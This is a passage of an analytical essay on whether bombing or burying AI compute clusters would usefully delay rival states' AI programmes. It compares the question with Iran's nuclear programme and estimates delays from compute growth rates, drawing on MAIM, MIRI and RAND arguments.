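An AI developer can copy a model's weights to another site before an attack, so it would not have to dig through a blocked tunnel to recover them. Bombing the cluster would therefore do little to eliminate a finished model, but it could interrupt the training of a new one until the developer found other chips.

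A single cascade could finish enriching Iran's whole surviving uranium stock. A few racks of chips could run a saved model, but they could not support a huge automated research programme or train a successor in any useful time. An AI programme that lost its chips would therefore have much more to replace than Iran did after losing its centrifuges, unless its owner had another large cluster.

Enriched uranium also keeps its value far better than a saved AI model. Iran's stock will be almost as useful for a weapon in twenty years as it is now. A saved model stays equally capable, but rivals' models improve, so its owner falls behind while waiting for new chips.

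Hackers who stole a model's weights would leave the owner with the original, whereas soldiers who seized Iran's uranium would deprive Iran of it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could use stolen models to stay competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind. A commenter defending *Superintelligence Strategy* under their essay counts such theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. If China could close the gap that way, it would have less reason to bomb AI clusters, and burying the clusters would not prevent the theft.

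### How much a delay would matter

Epoch AI's figures for the largest data centres give a rough idea of how much computing power a programme would lose through a delay. The computing power of these data centres rises 14-fold in about two years, or doubles about every 6.3 months. A programme that fell six months behind this trend would have about half the computing power it would otherwise have had, and one that fell two years behind would have a fourteenth.

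The same growth rate can turn the loss of chips into a delay. If a programme loses part of its computing power and then keeps growing at the same percentage rate, the delay is

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − share lost))

| Share of computing lost | Delay |
|---|---|
| 11%, the share that MIRI gives for Stuxnet | about 1 month |
| 50% | about 6 months |
| 75% | about a year |
| 90% | about 21 months |
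| 93% | about 2 years |

An attack that disabled one of ten equal sites would therefore delay the programme by about a month. An attacker would have to disable about half of the computing to cause the six-month delay in Delaney's estimate, and nearly all of it to cause a two-year delay.

Even these figures may be too high. If the programme kept receiving as many new chips as planned, the lost ones would soon be a small part of the total. A programme that lost half its computing would then be only about six weeks behind schedule after a year. The delay would depend largely on whether it could still get chips, just as Iran's recovery depended partly on its damaged centrifuge workshops. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the fragile supply of advanced AI hardware for months or years, which could matter more than the loss of any one cluster.

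AI progress also depends on more than computing power. Researchers can keep improving their methods while a cluster is down, although they need chips to test their ideas. These calculations therefore estimate only the delay to a programme's computing, and the delay to its models might be longer or shorter.

The value of a delay would depend on how far apart the rivals were. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. With a gap that size, delaying the leader by six months would let the follower catch up, if the follower's own work continued undisturbed. A two-year delay would put the former leader 18 months behind. The attacker could gain much less if the other side retaliated against the attacker's data centres.

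Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI systems took over AI research. If they are right, a short delay at that moment could matter more than a long one years earlier. But the attacker would have to recognise that moment, and the red line Hendrycks and Khoja propose is hard to observe. They expect AI-run research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. MIRI notes that others find a much faster process plausible.

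If Iran finished a nuclear bomb two years late, it would still have a bomb, but an AI model finished two years late might be far behind its rivals. The model would still be dangerous if it were powerful enough to threaten everyone. Delaying a rival's AI programme could therefore protect a state's relative position without removing the danger that worries Hendrycks and his co-authors.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope sabotage would give governments "some years" to negotiate a more stable arrangement with verification, so it would not have to stop AI development permanently. Iran and its opponents had eight months between the June 2025 strikes and the next war, but did not reach a lasting agreement. That is one case with particular governments, but it shows that a delay is not enough unless governments use it to reach an agreement.

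### Threats and retaliation

Threats did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, and Iran says it built underground because of them. Supporters of deterrence can reply that Iran accepted limits in 2015 and never openly built a bomb. Sanctions, diplomacy and Iran's own calculations also affected those choices, so nobody can say how much the threat of bombing contributed.

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that a project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the benefits of success. An attack that only delays an AI project is weak deterrence by denial. If its leaders believe that superintelligence would bring permanent security or dominance, they may accept the delay and continue. To deter them, a rival would have to threaten things outside the AI programme, which makes a wider war more likely.

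MIRI's critique also draws on exercises in which people played the American and Chinese governments. Both sides often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. The critique's author had not seen sabotage halt development in any exercise, but acknowledged that the sample was small.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MIRI underestimates the value of slowing the project, because repeated interference would show the owner how strongly rivals objected and make it spend money on protection. This could work even if no single attack achieved much. But the owner might retaliate against each attack, and Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

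Iran was much weaker than the countries that bombed it, but it blocked the Strait of Hormuz and attacked data centres in countries that had not bombed it. A nuclear power could retaliate far more severely. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", and an attacker does not need a retaliatory force to disable a project. But the attacker's leaders would still have to decide whether the delay was worth the retaliation that might follow.

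### Whether burial would steady a rivalry or provoke an attack

The case for burial is that a rival would gain less by attacking. Mazarr wants states to hide, disperse and harden parts of their AI systems, keep spare capacity, and promise not to attack each other's programmes. He compares this with the Cold War, when neither side could hope to destroy all the other's nuclear weapons and escape retaliation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also want to make AI systems more resilient so that conflict becomes less attractive.

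This approach works best if AI progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects. A state that can keep most of its computing after an attack need not fear every advance by its rival, and neither side needs to act on uncertain intelligence. He and two RAND colleagues had warned earlier that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because each side would watch the other for a threshold that neither could identify.

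Hendrycks and Khoja think heavy protection would have the opposite effect. In their view, a state that hardened its project while refusing inspections and ignoring earlier warnings would confirm its "belligerent intentions". They recommend avoiding hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The defender in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage a large underground data centre while its rival was still building it.

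Delaney suggests that a government seeking mutual vulnerability should build its data centres in remote places and accept somewhat weaker cybersecurity, so that rivals could observe them and sabotage would kill fewer people, while a government that wanted to race should harden them early and invest in distributed training. Digging a deep cavern would therefore suggest to rivals that its owner had chosen to race, even if the owner only wanted protection.

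Blocking the less violent forms of sabotage could also be dangerous. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of ballistic attack, which would be "dangerously unstable". Burial alone would not make a project that resistant, because it does not stop cyberattacks. But a government that buried its AI cluster under a mountain and also had very strong computer security might leave its rival to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

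Iran's experience gives both sides some support. Ehud Barak's 2012 warnings about a "zone of immunity" show how burial can create pressure to attack before it is too late. But Israel did not attack Fordow that year, and the plant operated for more than 13 years before the United States bombed it. By December 2026, Pickaxe Mountain had also gone about six years without a known air strike, perhaps because the unfinished site gave attackers little to destroy.

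An attacker might find it harder to wait if the target were an AI cluster. Its builder would probably install the chips last, so the site could go from empty halls to a powerful cluster within months. An attacker who expected that cluster to decide the race might want to strike before the chips arrived. But an early strike would mainly destroy tunnels, which are a small part of the cost, and the builder could keep using its surface clusters in the meantime.

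The attacker would also have less reason to hurry than Barak did. A completed gigawatt cluster would still depend on exposed power and cooling, so it could be attacked even after the halls were finished. The attacker would be under much more pressure to act early if the owner also protected the power and cooling, or divided the cluster among so many sites that disabling one or two hardly slowed it.
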